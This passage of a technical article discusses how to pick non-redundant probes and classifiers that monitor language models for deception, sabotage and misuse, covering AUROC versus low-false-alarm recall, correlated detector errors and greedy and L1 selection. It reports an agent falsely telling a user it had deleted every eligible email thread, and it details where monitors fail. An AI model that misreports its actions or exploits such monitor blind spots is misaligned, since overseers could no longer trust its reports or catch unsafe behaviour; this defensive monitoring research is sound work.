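# Choosing a Non-Redundant Set of Probes and Classifiers to Detect Unsafe Model Behaviour

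## What the detectors measure and why a set must be chosen

Companies that run large language models monitor them for unsafe behaviour, such as a user asking for help with a cyberattack, or a model lying about what it has done or sabotaging a task. They do much of this monitoring with detectors, which are small programs or separate models that score each input, output or internal state. A high score means the case looks unsafe. Detectors are now easy to make, and a developer can easily end up with a hundred of them. Many will flag and miss the same cases, so the developer has to choose a set in which each detector catches cases the others miss.

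### Probes and external classifiers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a long list of numbers attached to it, its activation vector, from which the later layers work out what comes next. A probe is a small classifier trained on these vectors. The commonest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector *h* by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

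score = *w*·*h* + *b*

To train a probe, a developer collects examples labelled safe or unsafe, runs them through the model, records the activations, and adjusts *w* and *b* until the unsafe examples score high and the safe ones low. The model itself does not change. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses the standard logistic loss. An example with label *y* (+1 for a falsehood, −1 otherwise) and score *s* adds log(1 + e^(−*ys*)) to the total loss. This term is close to zero when the score is large and its sign matches the label's, and it grows as the score moves further in the wrong direction. *Telling FIBS* uses the same set of examples to fit a separate probe at each of six depths in the model.

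A text has many tokens and needs a single score, so the developer also has to decide how to pool the token scores. Averaging over all tokens is simplest, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that it works badly on long inputs, because a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average. They instead keep a moving average of the token scores, with half the weight on the newest token, and take its highest value. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried both methods in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and their work informed the probes that Google DeepMind runs on its Gemini models against cyber misuse. The averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts. The moving-average version missed under 2% of them, but it flagged nearly 14% of long harmless prompts, against 0.5%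 for the plain average.

An external classifier is a separate model that reads the text, not the activations. The developer can fine-tune a model on labelled examples or prompt an ordinary language model to judge the case, but both options add the cost of running a second model. Cunningham and colleagues report that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen inputs for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet, and Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost. A probe needs far less extra compute because it reuses activations the model has already computed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a saving of six orders of magnitude for probes that performed about as well as medium-sized language models.

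Strictly speaking, a probe has no access to information that is missing from the input text. The activations are a fixed function of that text, so a perfect text classifier could match any probe, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows. Real classifiers are far from perfect, though, and a probe may detect in practice what a small text classifier would need much more data to learn.

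### AUROC and recall

Researchers usually report a detector's quality as AUROC, the area under the receiver-operating-characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1.

That definition doesn't include a threshold, but a detector in use must have one. When a score is above the threshold, the system blocks the request, calls a more expensive check or asks a person to look. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is therefore the more practical measure. The developer sets the threshold to flag, say, 1% of safe cases, and calculates the share of unsafe cases that score above it.

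A detector can have a high AUROC and still have no recall at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose that 2% of safe cases score above every unsafe case, and that every unsafe case scores above the other 98%. The detector's AUROC is 0.98, but its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is zero, because a threshold high enough to flag only 1% of safe cases is above the score of every unsafe case.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case. The researchers gave AI agents 477 tasks in simulated everyday applications such as email and shopping, each with some pressure that conflicted with the user's request, and compared what the agents reported with what they had done. One agent used up its query quota, deleted no emails and told the user that it had deleted every eligible thread. This is falsification, an explicit claim that the execution record contradicts. The researchers replayed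 the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, trained a logistic-regression probe for falsification on its activations at layer 27, and used the highest token score in each run as that run's score.

The probe was tested on 37 runs with falsification and 295 without, all from Gemini models. Its AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught all 37 falsified runs, but it caught only 21 (56.8%) at a 2% rate and 7 (18.9%) at 1%. The probe is therefore excellent for a developer who can tolerate a 5% false-alarm rate, but misses most falsification for one who can tolerate only 1%.

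The 1% false-alarm rate probably also understates how many harmless runs would be flagged. Zhang and colleagues count false alarms per harmless turn but recall per run, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. Gao gives the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* turns as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, if each turn has a false-alarm rate *p* and the alarms are independent. For 16 turns at 1%, that comes to about 15% of harmless runs. Without independence, it could be anywhere between 1% and 16%.

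Other studies show the same gap. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to spot conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. The probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on unfamiliar data, yet the best of them caught only 43% of cases at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Gao reports a more extreme case, in which a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 unsafe cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. That failure was partly due to the threshold rather than the probe's ranking of cases, because Gao had set the threshold on earlier cases and it produced no false alarms on the test cases either.

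Some evidence suggests that AUROC can rank candidate detectors in the wrong order. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five probes on unfamiliar examples of deception. The one with the lowest AUROC, 0.571, caught slightly more at a 1% false-alarm rate than one with 0.679 (2.3% against 1.8%), but these numbers are so small that the difference could be noise. Gao got a clearer reversal by retraining a probe to optimize only for low false-alarm rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while recall at a 10% false-alarm rate rose from 78% to 81%. But this experiment was exploratory, and using the same method to target a 5% rate made recall much worse.

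The weakness of recall at one threshold is that it depends on very few cases. With fewer than 100 safe examples, a 1% false-alarm rate cannot be measured. Cunningham and colleagues compromise by computing the area under the curve with false-alarm rates on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so that the low rates they care about dominate the result and no single threshold decides it.

### Why detectors make the same mistakes

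Researchers can easily end up with a large pool of candidate detectors. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 random starting points. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found a direction in a model's activations that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it, and repeated the process until they had 20 such directions in a small model and nearly 100 in larger ones. But these directions don't each provide independent evidence, because detectors that look different can fail on the same inputs for several reasons.

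- **The same activations.** Probes on one model work from the same numbers, or from numbers at neighbouring layers that depend on one another. If the model does not represent some feature of a case, no probe on it can recover that feature.
- **The same labelled examples.** A kind of attack that is missing from the training set is missing for every detector trained on it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the two safeguards whose failures correlated most were probes on one network with one training pool, at 0.646, though that was only 0.026 above the study's null value.
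- **The same prompt templates.** *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) examined 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, explained 70.6% of the variance in their performance. Changing the layer while keeping the prompt may therefore produce less variety than it seems to.
- **The same label-giving model.** In the work of McKenzie and colleagues GPT-4o wrote the training texts and also labelled the test cases, and they concede that their probes may simply have learned GPT-4o's idea of "high-stakes". Every detector trained on those labels would inherit its blind spots, and a test with labels from the same source would not reveal them.
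- **Cases that are hard for everyone.** A well-disguised request can defeat two detectors that have nothing else in common.

How much each of these contributes is hard to say. The best measurements come from a related problem, in which language models judge other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges pick the better of two answers and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. They use this to calculate an effective number of judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation. For these ten judges the result is about 3.5, so even a modest correlation removes well over half of the independent evidence.

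Among the strongest models Hossain and colleagues tested, judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company (correlations of 0.42 and 0.40). On one of their two datasets, adjusting for item difficulty hardly changed the average correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found more shared errors among models with the same developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two quite different kinds of judge and found them wrong in the same places, but could not determine which of several causes was responsible. None of these judges was a safety detector, so the figures shouldn't be applied to safety detectors, but detectors built from similar models and data may also share errors.

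### Combining scores, and what an extra detector costs

A developer with several detectors has to turn their scores into one decision. The simplest rule flags a case if any detector fires. Another rule averages the scores, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) does with a probe and a small external classifier. Averaging makes sense only if the scores are on comparable scales. The developer can also fit weights, usually with a second logistic regression on the detectors' scores. Unlike a plain average, fitted weights can discount a detector that duplicates another.

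Compute is the first reason not to keep every external classifier. Ten classifiers that each use 25% as much compute as the model they protect would together use two and a half times as much as the model. Running detectors in sequence reduces this. Kramár and colleagues call the language-model classifier only when the probe's result is inconclusive, and one such pairing had a lower error than the classifier alone while using about a fiftieth of the compute. Probes use so little compute that it hardly matters, so the case against keeping all of them has to rest on false alarms and data.

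Under the "any fires" rule, ten independent detectors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, flag 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, of safe cases. Ten copies of one detector flag only 1%, but catch nothing that the first copy did not. To bring the overall rate for the independent detectors back to 1%, each would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, at which it would catch fewer unsafe cases. Under this rule, a developer would therefore like detectors that agree on safe cases, which keeps false alarms down, and disagree on unsafe ones.

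Zhang and colleagues' results show that adding detectors can reduce the number of unsafe runs caught. Besides the falsification probe, they trained probes for concealment (leaving out a known, material fact) and equivocation (evasive wording), and flagged a run if any of the three fired. The broader target added only two unsafe runs to the original 37. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the combination caught 14 of the 39, whereas the falsification probe alone had caught 21 of the 37. The combination would have caught at least those 21 if the falsification probe had kept its own threshold, so the thresholds must have been raised to offset the other two probes' false alarms.

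False alarms matter a lot because unsafe cases are rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that flags 1% of the safe ones raises about a hundred false alarms for every harmful request. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks when they set their thresholds.

The shortage of data is most serious for fitted weights. A hundred probes need a hundred weights, and AgentDecept's test had 37 examples of falsification. A regression with more weights than unsafe examples can fit the sample perfectly and still predict new cases poorly.

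### The choice as a formal problem

Let *P* be the candidate pool. The developer picks a set *S* from *P*, a rule *g* that combines the scores of its members, and a threshold *t*, so as to

maximise Pr(*g*(*S*, *x*) > *t* | *x* is unsafe)

subject to Pr(*g*(*S*, *x*) > *t* | *x* is safe) ≤ *α* and cost(*S*) ≤ *B*.

Here *x* is a future case, *α* is the false-alarm budget, and *B* limits compute or the number of detectors. For a single monitor with a fixed score, this is Gao's formulation. Choosing *S* makes the problem difficult because a detector's value depends on which others are in the set. A copy of the best detector may be the second-best candidate on its own, yet it has a marginal gain of zero when added to a set that already contains the original. There are also about 75 million ways to pick five detectors from a hundred, and if a developer tries enough of them on a few dozen unsafe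 cases, some will look excellent by luck. Finally, the probabilities concern future cases, while the developer has only past ones, which are often synthetic.

There are four main ways to choose a set of detectors, and no published experiment appears to have compared them on a single pool of safety probes. The first keeps the detectors that predict best together, judging each candidate by how much it improves the combined score. The second penalises overlap directly, preferring candidates that track the label while repeating as little as possible of what the chosen detectors already provide. The third treats deception, sabotage and harmful requests as different problems and chooses one detector for each kind of behaviour. The fourth and strictest admits only detectors that have passed a test for confounders, which are properties, such as alarming words, that accompany the unsafe behaviour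 in the training data but are not part of the behaviour itself. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found activation scores that tracked broad signs of risk rather than whether the text broke the rule in question.

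## Choosing the detectors that predict best together

The first of the four approaches judges a set of detectors only by how well its combined score separates unsafe cases from safe ones. The argument for it is that the system acts only on the combined score, so the developer should pick the set that makes this score most accurate. Redundancy needs no separate rule, because a detector that repeats the others adds no accuracy and the developer drops it. The developer also doesn't have to define what makes two detectors "similar", which is an advantage because two highly correlated detectors can still be more accurate together than either is alone.

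Statisticians call this problem variable selection or feature selection, and here the variables are the detectors' scores. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give three reasons for selecting variables: better predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. This approach aims for better predictions. It can also favour faster and cheaper detectors if the developer divides each detector's marginal gain by the time or money it requires.

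### Ranking detectors singly and judging them jointly

Testing each candidate alone and keeping the top few can produce a very poor set, because it ignores the correlations between candidates. Das and Kempe (2011) call this method the "oblivious" algorithm for that reason in *Submodular meets Spectral*. An example with four invented probes shows the problem.

Suppose each probe's scores are normally distributed with variance 1 in both the safe and unsafe classes, and the mean is higher by *d* in the unsafe class. Correlations between probes are measured within each class and are the same in both. Probe A is the best on its own, with *d* = 2. Probe B is nearly as good (*d* = 1.8) and has a correlation of 0.9 with A. Probe C is weak (*d* = 1) and uncorrelated with A. Probe D has the same average score in both classes (*d* = 0), but has a correlation of 0.7 with A.

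Let *δ* be the list of gaps for the probes in a set and Σ the matrix of their within-class covariances. The best combined score weights the probes by Σ⁻¹*δ*. It puts the two class means *M* standard deviations apart, where

*M*² = *δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*.

To get the AUROC, take the combined score of a random unsafe case and subtract that of a random safe one. In units of the score's standard deviation, the difference has mean *M* and variance 2, so it is positive with probability Φ(*M*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the set consists of A and one other probe X, with correlation *ρ*, the formula becomes

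*M*² = *d*_A² + (*d*_X − *ρd*_A)² / (1 − *ρ*²).

The second term is what X adds.

| Probe | *d* | Correlation with A | AUROC alone | AUROC with A | Recall with A at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | – | 0.921 | 0.921 (A alone) | 37% (A alone) |
| B | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.898 | 0.921 | 37% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.760 | 0.943 | 46% |
| D | 0 | 0.7 | 0.500 | 0.976 | 68% |

A developer who ranks the probes individually and keeps the top two would choose A and B, but B would add nothing to A. B's gap of 1.8 is exactly 0.9 times A's gap, so B amounts to a noisy copy of A. The best probe to pair with A is D, which ranked last and does no better than chance by itself.

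D helps because it measures noise in A. Suppose A responds to both deception and emotional language, while D responds only to emotional language. An honest but emotional text then gets a high score from A, and a high score from D indicates that emotional language is the reason. The best combined score is A − 0.7 × D. Subtracting 0.7 × D leaves the gap between the classes at 2, because D's average is the same in both classes, but it cuts the variance within each class from 1 to 0.51. This puts the classes 2.8 standard deviations apart instead of 2. The improvement holds only as long as the correlation between A and D stays the same in new data. Guyon and Elisseeff note more generally that a variable that is useless by itself can improve a prediction when combined with others.

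Some real probes use a similar subtraction. *Telling FIBS* adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to the end of a transcript, fills in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's answer, and takes the difference between the probe's two scores. Anything in the transcript that shifts both scores equally cancels out. Every probe tested on the larger Qwen models did better with this method on false answers to politically sensitive questions, but the improvement could have come from the subtraction, the added question, or both.

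The gain from D also depends on how the developer combines the scores. A plain average of A and D lowers the AUROC to 0.778, much worse than A alone, because it adds D's noise instead of subtracting it. So a detector's marginal gain always depends on both the set it joins and the combining rule. In AgentDecept, for example, adding two weaker probes worsened detection under the "any fires" rule, but fitted weights could have given them little or no influence.

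*Telling FIBS* gives some evidence on whether to use averaging or joint fitting. Two of its designs train a separate probe at each layer and average the scores, while two others learn from several layers at once. With Kimi K3 as the monitored model, the averaged designs detected sabotage with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.94, and both joint designs reached 0.98. But the joint designs also read more tokens, which may explain the difference, and on the other large models the AUROCs of all four designs were within 0.05 of each other.

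### Greedy forward selection

With a hundred candidates, a developer cannot fit every possible set. The standard alternative is greedy forward selection, which builds the set one detector at a time:

1. Divide the labelled cases into, say, five parts, keeping near-identical cases in the same part.
2. For each candidate, fit the combining rule on four parts and measure its accuracy on the fifth. Repeat until each part has served once as the test, and average the results. Keep the best candidate.
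3. Add each remaining candidate in turn to the detectors already kept, refit all the weights, and measure accuracy in the same way. The improvement over the current set is the candidate's cross-validated marginal gain. Keep the candidate with the largest gain.
4. Repeat step 3 until the set reaches its budget, or until the best remaining gain is too small to distinguish from noise.

Choosing five detectors from a hundred this way means testing 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 + 96 = 490 sets instead of all 75 million. In the four-probe example, the first round picks A and the second picks D. If C is uncorrelated with D as well as with A, adding it next raises the AUROC to 0.982.

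The refitting in step 3 is essential because a new detector can change the best weights for the old ones. Measuring on held-out cases also matters, because adding a detector nearly always improves a fitted rule's score slightly on its own training data, even if the detector is pure noise. Cross-validation removes most of this false improvement, but some of it returns when a developer tries hundreds of candidates on the same held-out cases.

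The developer also has to choose what to measure. Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is closest to the real goal, but with 37 unsafe cases it moves in steps of 2.7 percentage points, so many candidates will tie. The logistic loss changes smoothly with every score and gives a steadier ranking, but it can also improve because of changes in scores far from the threshold that the system will use. A reasonable compromise is to select detectors by their loss and then check recall.

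### When greedy selection can be trusted

Greedy selection may miss the best set because it evaluates so few. How much value it can lose depends on submodularity, or diminishing returns. A measure of a set's value is submodular if the gain from adding a given detector never grows as the set gets larger. If the measure is submodular and never falls when the set grows, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the value of the best set of the same size. This is a classic result by Nemhauser and colleagues, cited in *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016).

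Probe D breaks this condition because its gain is zero when the set is empty and large when the set contains A. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor, because it suppresses noise in another variable. One common measure, *R*², is the share of the variation in the target (here the safe or unsafe label) that a linear combination of the variables explains. In earlier work, Das and Kempe showed that *R*² is submodular if there are no "conditional suppressors". Real data often contain suppressors, so they later measured how far a problem departs from submodularity.

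Their submodularity ratio compares the gains from adding detectors separately with the gain from adding them together. Let *f* be the measure of value, *L* a set that the developer already has, and *T* a group of up to *k* further detectors. The ratio is

*γ* = min over *L* and *T* of [sum over *x* in *T* of (*f*(*L* ∪ {*x*}) − *f*(*L*))] / [*f*(*L* ∪ *T*) − *f*(*L*)],

where *L* ranges over the subsets of what greedy selection picks. If the measure is submodular, *γ* is at least 1. A low *γ* means that some group is worth much more together than its members are worth separately. For A and D, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, *R*² is 0.5 for A, 0 for D and 0.662 for the pair, so adding both to an empty set gives a ratio of 0.5/0.662, or 0.755.

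Das and Kempe proved that greedy selection of *k* variables achieves at least 1 − *e*^(−*γ*) of the best possible *R*². The proof bounds the gap between the current *R*² and the best possible *R*². At any stage, adding all the variables in the best set would close this gap. By the definition of *γ*, their separate gains add up to at least *γ* times the gap. There are at most *k* of them, so at least one has a gain of at least *γ*/*k* times the gap, and greedy selection picks a variable with at least that gain. Each round therefore shrinks the gap to at most (1 − *γ*/*k*) times its previous size. After *k* rounds, the gap is at most (1 − *γ*/*k*)^*k* times the best possible *R*², which is no more than *e*^(−*γ*) times it.

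The guarantee is the familiar 63% with *γ* = 1 and 33% with *γ* = 0.4. Elenberg and colleagues extended it from *R*² to other measures, including the likelihood that logistic regression maximises, provided that the measure's curvature stays within certain limits. They also give a much weaker guarantee, *γ*/*k*, for ranking detectors individually. For five detectors and *γ* = 1, that is only 20%, because the five best detectors may be five copies of one.

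Greedy selection fails when the detectors in the best set predict poorly alone but well together. Suppose the pool contains A, D and two more probes, E with *d* = 0.6 and F with *d* = 0. E and F have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and none with A or D. F measures nearly all the noise in E, so together they reach an AUROC of 0.999. A developer who selects two probes greedily misses this pair, picking A first and then D, which together reach only 0.976. With equal class sizes, *γ* for this pool is below 0.05, so the theorem guarantees less than 5% of the best *R*², but greedy selection gets 81% of it. The guarantee describes the worst case, and a developer can expect to do far better in most pools.

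Das and Kempe's experiments support this. They used data on house prices, World Bank data for predicting life expectancy, and synthetic data. Each dataset had at most 29 variables, few enough to find the best set by exhaustive search. For sets of two to eight variables, greedy selection was optimal or close to it on all three datasets, and ranking the variables individually did worst. On the real data, *γ* was mostly below 0.4, which gives a guarantee of about 33%, and greedy selection did much better than that.

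The two real datasets also contained pairs of almost identical variables, which makes the result relevant to probes. Older guarantees depended on how strongly any two variables were correlated, so they were nearly useless for such data. The submodularity ratio stayed higher because near-duplicates harm greedy selection only when the small difference between them predicts the target, as it does for E and F. Two ordinary copies of a probe do no harm, because once greedy selection has picked one, adding the other brings no gain.

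However, none of these variables was a safety detector, and Das and Kempe measured *R*² on the same data that they used to select the variables. Their results show that greedy selection finds a set that fits the available data well, but not that the set will do well on new cases. The theorems have the same limit, and they don't cover AUROC or recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. They also don't cover cross-validated accuracy, which can fall when a developer adds a detector.

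### Selection with an L1 penalty

A second method considers all the candidates at once. The developer fits a logistic regression on the detectors' scores but adds a penalty for the size of the weights, and so minimises

total logistic loss + *λ* Σⱼ |*w*ⱼ|,

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of detector *j*. The second term is the L1 penalty, and *λ* controls its strength. The developer first puts all the scores on a common scale, since otherwise a detector with large numbers would need only a small weight and escape most of the penalty.

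This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Moving a weight away from zero adds *λ* per unit to the penalty, however small the move, so a detector gets a nonzero weight only if that reduces the loss at a faster rate. A penalty on the squares of the weights adds almost nothing near zero, so it leaves most detectors with small nonzero weights. At a high enough *λ* every weight is zero, and as the developer lowers *λ*, detectors start to get nonzero weights. In the four-probe example, D cannot be the first because it doesn't reduce the loss by itself. Once A has a positive weight, giving D a negative weight does reduce the loss.

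L1 selection handles duplicates less neatly than greedy selection. If two detectors are identical, the penalty is the same however the weight is divided between them. If they are nearly identical, chance variation in the sample can determine which one is kept. A developer who repeats the procedure on new data could therefore get a different list of detectors, though the combined score may hardly change.

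The penalty also makes the regression less likely to select suppressors. In the example with E and F, the ideal weights are about +30 for E and −30 for F, a total size of about 60, while the ideal weights for A and D have a total size of less than 7. Unless *λ* is very small, the regression will therefore avoid E and F, even though they are the more accurate pair. This may be desirable, since weights that large would magnify a slight change in either probe.

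Das and Kempe note that the developer sets *λ* rather than the number of detectors, so has to try several values to get a set of the desired size. Elenberg and colleagues note that guarantees of recovering exactly the right variables require strong assumptions about how the variables are related. In Das and Kempe's experiments, L1 selection did somewhat worse than greedy selection on every dataset. Its main advantage is speed with a large pool, so a developer could use it to cut hundreds of candidates to a few dozen and then select greedily among those.

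### Conditional mutual information

Both of these methods depend on a particular combining rule, usually a weighted sum. Conditional mutual information measures what a new detector adds without assuming any rule. For a candidate *X*, a label *Y* and a set *S* of detectors already chosen, it is

*I*(*X*;*Y*|*S*) = *H*(*Y*|*S*) − *H*(*Y*|*S*,*X*).

*H*(*Y*|*S*) is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, for someone who knows the scores in *S*. The difference is how much of that uncertainty *X* removes. It is zero exactly when *X* adds no information about the label beyond the scores in *S*.

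Probe B adds no information once A's score is known. B's score then has the same distribution for safe and unsafe cases, so no rule could use it to improve on A. Probe D does add information. Suppose safe and unsafe cases are equally common, safe cases average 0 on both A and D, and a case scores 2 on A. The probability that it is unsafe is then 88%. If the case is safe, its high score on A must come from noise that D shares, so D's expected score is 1.4. If it is unsafe, D's expected score is 0. A score of 0 on D therefore raises the probability that the case is unsafe to 98%, and a score of 1.4 lowers it to 52%.

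With a perfect combining rule, adding detector *X* to the set *S* would reduce the average logistic loss, measured in bits, by exactly the conditional mutual information *I*(*X*;*Y*|*S*). A developer who selects greedily on the logistic loss is therefore estimating the same quantity, but counts only the information that the chosen rule can use. For example, a weighted sum would miss the information in a pair of detectors that signal danger only when they disagree.

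Conditional mutual information is hard to estimate. Even if ten detectors each give only a yes or a no, they can produce 1,024 combinations of answers, and a test with a few dozen unsafe cases will have no unsafe cases for nearly all of them. Developers therefore use approximations that compare detectors two at a time, of which mRMR is the best known. Conditional mutual information also averages over all cases, so a detector can score well by reducing uncertainty about cases that the system would never flag.

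### Experiments that measure added value

Most published comparisons test one detector against another, which doesn't measure how much a detector adds to the others. In *Telling FIBS*, the best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two collections of simulated sabotage tasks, against 97.7% and 97.6% for the best monitors that read only the text of the agent's actions. On one of the monitored models, a probe also flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more sabotage steps than a text monitor at a 1% false-alarm rate. These results favour the probe if the developer can have only one detector, but they don't show whether the text monitor catches any of the steps that the probe misses. Similar scores don't show whether two detectors miss the same cases either. On eight models trained to hide a goal, the median AUROC was 90.8% for one probe and 91.3% for a simple measure of which answer the model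 gave a higher probability, and combining these two detectors could help a lot or hardly at all.

In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack and colleagues (2025) compared a language-model monitor's accuracy when it saw only the text of a conversation with its accuracy when it also saw a deception probe's scores for each token. The difference is the probe's marginal gain when the set already contains a text monitor and that monitor combines the two signals. They describe the gains as weak but encouraging. A small gain doesn't prove that the probe is redundant with the text, because the language model may also use the scores poorly.

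In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, to find out whether probes trained on the features of a sparse autoencoder add anything to ordinary probes. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given token, in the hope that each feature stands for a recognisable concept. For each of 113 classification tasks, the researchers trained five standard kinds of probe on the activations of Gemma-2-9B, chose the best one on validation data, and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated the process with the autoencoder probes added to the options. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test because it measures whether adding a new kind of probe (an arrow) improves the existing set (the quiver).

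Average test AUROC fell slightly when autoencoder probes were available, although one scored best on the validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks. An extra option can lower test performance if its validation score overstates how well it works. The researchers also tried very small training sets and unbalanced classes, where they expected the autoencoder's features to help most, and again found no average improvement.

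A follow-up shows how much the value of a new probe depends on the probes a developer already has. When all the probes read only the last token, autoencoder probes beat the standard ones on 2.2% of tasks. When only the autoencoder probes could use every token, this rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once Kantamneni and colleagues let the standard probes use every token too, so more than half of the apparent advantage came from limiting the standard probes to the last token.

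Still, the quiver test picks one probe for each task and never combines two scores, so probe D would not improve the result, since nobody would choose D over A. The researchers also ranked the autoencoder features one at a time, by the difference between their averages in the two classes, before fitting an L1-penalised regression. That ranking would have removed a feature that behaved like D. The result is strong evidence that autoencoder probes are poor replacements for ordinary ones, but weaker evidence that they add nothing in combination. Most of the tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines, were also unrelated to safety.

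The third experiment comes from *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. It concerns a language model's errors in predicting the next token, but the same design would also apply to unsafe behaviour. The existing detector is the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its most likely next token. The candidate addition is a linear probe on the middle layers, which Carmichael trained to find tokens that the model predicts worse than its confidence would suggest.

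On GPT-2, the probe's score correlated at 0.514 with the size of the error. When Carmichael controlled for confidence and the overall size of the activations, the correlation fell to 0.289. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed 60% of the correlation on average. A developer who tested the probe alone would have greatly overestimated what it adds.

Carmichael then counted the errors that the probe flagged and the confidence monitor did not. On GPT-2, these were 10.8% of all errors when each monitor flagged 10% of tokens, and 14.9% when each flagged 20%. A monitor that flags tokens at random would also catch some errors that the confidence monitor misses. If it flags 10% of tokens, it will flag about 10% of the errors, and the confidence monitor will have missed most of those. Carmichael calculates that these additional errors would be 8.1% of all errors at the 10% rate and 13.0%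 at the 20% rate. The probe's advantage over random flagging is therefore 2.7 percentage points at the 10% rate and 1.9 at the 20% rate.

Even that comparison favours the probe, because two monitors together flag more tokens than one. The random baseline implies that confidence alone catches about 19% of errors when it flags 10% of tokens, and about 35% when it flags 20%. When confidence and the probe each flag 10% of tokens, together they catch about 30% of errors and flag between 15% and 20% of tokens. Confidence alone would catch between about 28% and 35% of errors if it flagged that many. So adding the probe is at best about two percentage points better than lowering the threshold on the existing confidence monitor, and could be five points worse. A rule with fitted weights might do better than flagging every token that either monitor flags, but Carmichael's count doesn't include one.

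Carmichael also applied the probe, without retraining, to three instruction-tuned models on three question-answering tests. At a 20% flag rate, errors flagged by the probe but not by confidence made up between 10.9% and 13.4% of all errors in seven of the nine combinations of model and test. These figures don't establish that the probe added anything, because the tests have no random baseline and a random monitor reached 13.0% on GPT-2 at the same flag rate. On a set of fluent but false statements, the kind of error closest to deception, the probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57.

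## Penalising detectors that repeat one another

To select for joint prediction, a developer has to measure what each candidate adds to the set, and each measurement uses up labelled unsafe cases, which are scarce. The second approach replaces this measurement with two easier ones. The developer estimates how well each candidate detects unsafe behaviour on its own and how far its scores repeat those of the detectors already in the set, then subtracts the second estimate from the first. The developer may therefore choose a weaker candidate over a stronger one that mostly repeats the set.

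### The case for a penalty

Overlap is easy to measure because it needs no labels. The developer runs two detectors on ordinary traffic and correlates their scores. If the detectors are unrelated, the standard error of that correlation is about 1/√*n* for *n* cases. It would be 0.16 with the 37 falsified runs in AgentDecept's test, and it is 0.003 with 100,000 unlabelled requests. A developer with hardly any unsafe examples can therefore still identify the near-copies in a pool of a hundred detectors very precisely.

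Comparing detectors in pairs also takes less data than judging whole sets. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, tested both approaches on GISETTE, a handwriting-recognition task with 5,000 features, some of them decoys with no connection to the label. Even with 6,000 training examples, a rule that estimated the full conditional mutual information could pick only 13 features before all the rest looked equally useless. Its test error was 8.1%, and two of the ten features it used were decoys. The pairwise rule mRMR, described below, had an error of 2.9% and picked no decoys. This comparison is somewhat unfair to joint selection, because Brown and colleagues cut each feature into ten bins and counted combinations, which quickly leaves too few examples of each combination. A logistic regression on ten detectors' scores needs less data because it estimates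 only eleven numbers.

Another argument for the penalty is that, if two sets of detectors catch known kinds of unsafe case equally well, the more varied set may be more likely to catch new ones. Cross-validation doesn't measure this advantage because it tests detectors only on the kinds of case the developer has already collected. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that detectors whose scores differ on familiar cases also fail on different unfamiliar ones, which a later section tests.

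Finally, repetition can do actual harm when the combining rule is fixed in advance. A developer with too little data to fit weights jointly might treat the detectors as independent evidence and add up their contributions. For the four invented probes of the previous section, this means weighting each probe's score by its gap *d* between the class means. With A (*d* = 2) and B (*d* = 1.8), the combined score is 2 × A + 1.8 × B.

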